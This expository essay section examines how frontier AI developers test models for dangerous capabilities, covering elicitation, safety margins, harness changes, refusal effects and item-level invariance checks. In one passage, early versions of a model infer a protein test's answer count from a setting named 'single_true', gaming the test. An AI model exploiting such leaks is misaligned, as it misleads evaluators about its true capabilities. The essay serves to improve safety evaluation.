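Industry guidance now treats elicitation as part of a valid test. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, calls for proper elicitation, consistent protocols across models, suitable controls and baselines, and an analysis of statistical uncertainty. The first two can conflict because the same protocol will suit some models better than others. Good elicitation should take priority in a safety decision about a single model, but consistency matters more when a developer says that a new model is no more dangerous than the last one.

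Safety frameworks have similar requirements. METR (2025), an independent evaluator, has annotated one framework to show which parts derive from the European Union's Code of Practice. That framework requires state-of-the-art elicitation and "appropriate safety margins". Another, on METR's website, commits the developer to trying several agent scaffolds and setting its thresholds conservatively. These rules are sensible, but they leave open how large a margin should be and how an evaluator would show that the elicitation was good enough.

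OpenAI tested Astra with various prompts and scaffolds where relevant, and calls the results a "lower bound on potential capabilities". It acknowledges that more prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or other scaffolds could reveal more capability. This is consistent with its description of the refusal-adjusted scores as an upper bound, because that bound covers only the effect of refusals in the runs OpenAI carried out.

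Reading the transcripts can reveal faults in a test that aren't visible in the scores. In one protein test, the model had to find the single working molecule among five candidates without being told how many worked. OpenAI, which is retiring the test, discovered that some unfinished versions of Astra had worked out the number from a setting whose name contained "single_true". Astra and its helpful-only version both scored 0.0%. If the grader accepts only an answer that names the one working molecule, picking one at random would score about 20%. A score of zero would then suggest that the model was answering in the wrong way, perhaps by naming several candidates, and would be weak evidence about its knowledge of proteins.

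Changes to a harness can also affect these tests. Anthropic updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which has the same questions as the virology test in the table, so that newer models could use their reasoning settings. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 under the old version. Under the new one, they scored 0.55 and 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful. With 322 questions, a seven-point swing in the gap between the models could be chance. All four scores are also far above the human experts' average of 0.22, so the conclusion about risk is the same under both versions. A swing of that size would matter much more for a model close to a threshold.

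With human red teams, elicitation also depends on the person. Two of Anthropic's three chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it zero out of four. Anthropic's science fellows also tried the exercise and found that they needed their expertise to phrase questions that got useful answers. In a similar exercise with Mythos 5.2, teams had serious practical problems that may have come from the product and its tools, not from the model, according to Anthropic's system card (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Some of the teams' low ratings may therefore reflect failed elicitation. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is below the relevant biology threshold, but wants Anthropic to make clear what result would have crossed it.

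Nobody can work out a margin without a stated result. If the threshold is 80% on a 60-question test, a model whose true accuracy is exactly 80% will score below it more than 40% of the time through sampling error alone. To miss such a model less than 5% of the time, the developer would have to act on any score of 43 out of 60 (72%) or more. This eight-point margin doesn't allow for poor prompts or an unsuitable scaffold.

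Google DeepMind has added a kind of margin to its framework. According to the summary in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, new "tracked" capability levels trigger an assessment and some mitigation before a model reaches a critical level. The developer therefore starts to act while a modest underestimate of the model's capability would still be harmless. The margin offers less protection if elicitation fails completely, since the model would then appear to be below the tracked level too.

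### What invariance checks could add

Many of these thresholds are based on human scores. OpenAI set three of its four biology thresholds near the 80th percentile of a group of experts. Comparing a model's score with theirs assumes that the test measures the same thing in models as in people, and the chemistry test that compared chatbots with students shows how badly this assumption can fail. A model might score below the experts because it fails a few types of question that hardly affect its usefulness to an attacker, or above them because it has memorized facts that can't replace laboratory practice. Comparing its answers with the experts' item by item would show whether the total score hides such differences.

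Evaluators could also compare the released model with its helpful-only version on each type of question, under more than one harness. Pairing each dangerous question with a harmless one that takes similar skills would help. If the released model did badly only on the dangerous questions, and the helpful-only version did well on both, refusal would be the likely explanation. If both versions did badly only on the dangerous questions, harm aversion might have survived the helpful-only training, or the models might never have learned the dangerous material. Evaluators couldn't distinguish these two explanations from the comparison alone, but they would know what to investigate next.

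Replacing the dangerous questions with harmless ones makes elicitation easier to trust, but it also makes it less certain that the test covers the dangerous skill. OpenAI's protein-mutation test uses a human protein that poses no threat in itself, so models should be less likely to refuse. A low score is then reassuring only if dangerous work requires the same skill as working with that protein.

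Item-level checks would miss a fault that made every question harder by the same amount, as the Rasch example showed. They could also raise false alarms if a single total score combined several abilities, as in the HarmBench audit, so an evaluator would have to compare refusal, factual knowledge and practical troubleshooting separately.

The biggest obstacle is a lack of data. A DIF analysis of single items needs many examinees, but a developer may have only a few closely related models: a release candidate, a helpful-only version and some earlier snapshots. The tests are also often short. With 30 dangerous and 30 harmless questions, the difference between a model's two scores has a standard error of up to 13 percentage points, so even a 20-point effect could be chance. Some of Anthropic's biology results are based on only two long tasks or ten target pathogens.

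Developers could partly overcome this problem by pooling results. OpenAI, Anthropic and SecureBio have each run the virology test on their own selection of models. If they shared coded item-level results of the kind described earlier, with refusals marked, researchers could study the results on each item across many more models. Their published totals are hard to combine because the organizations treat refusals differently and use different harnesses.
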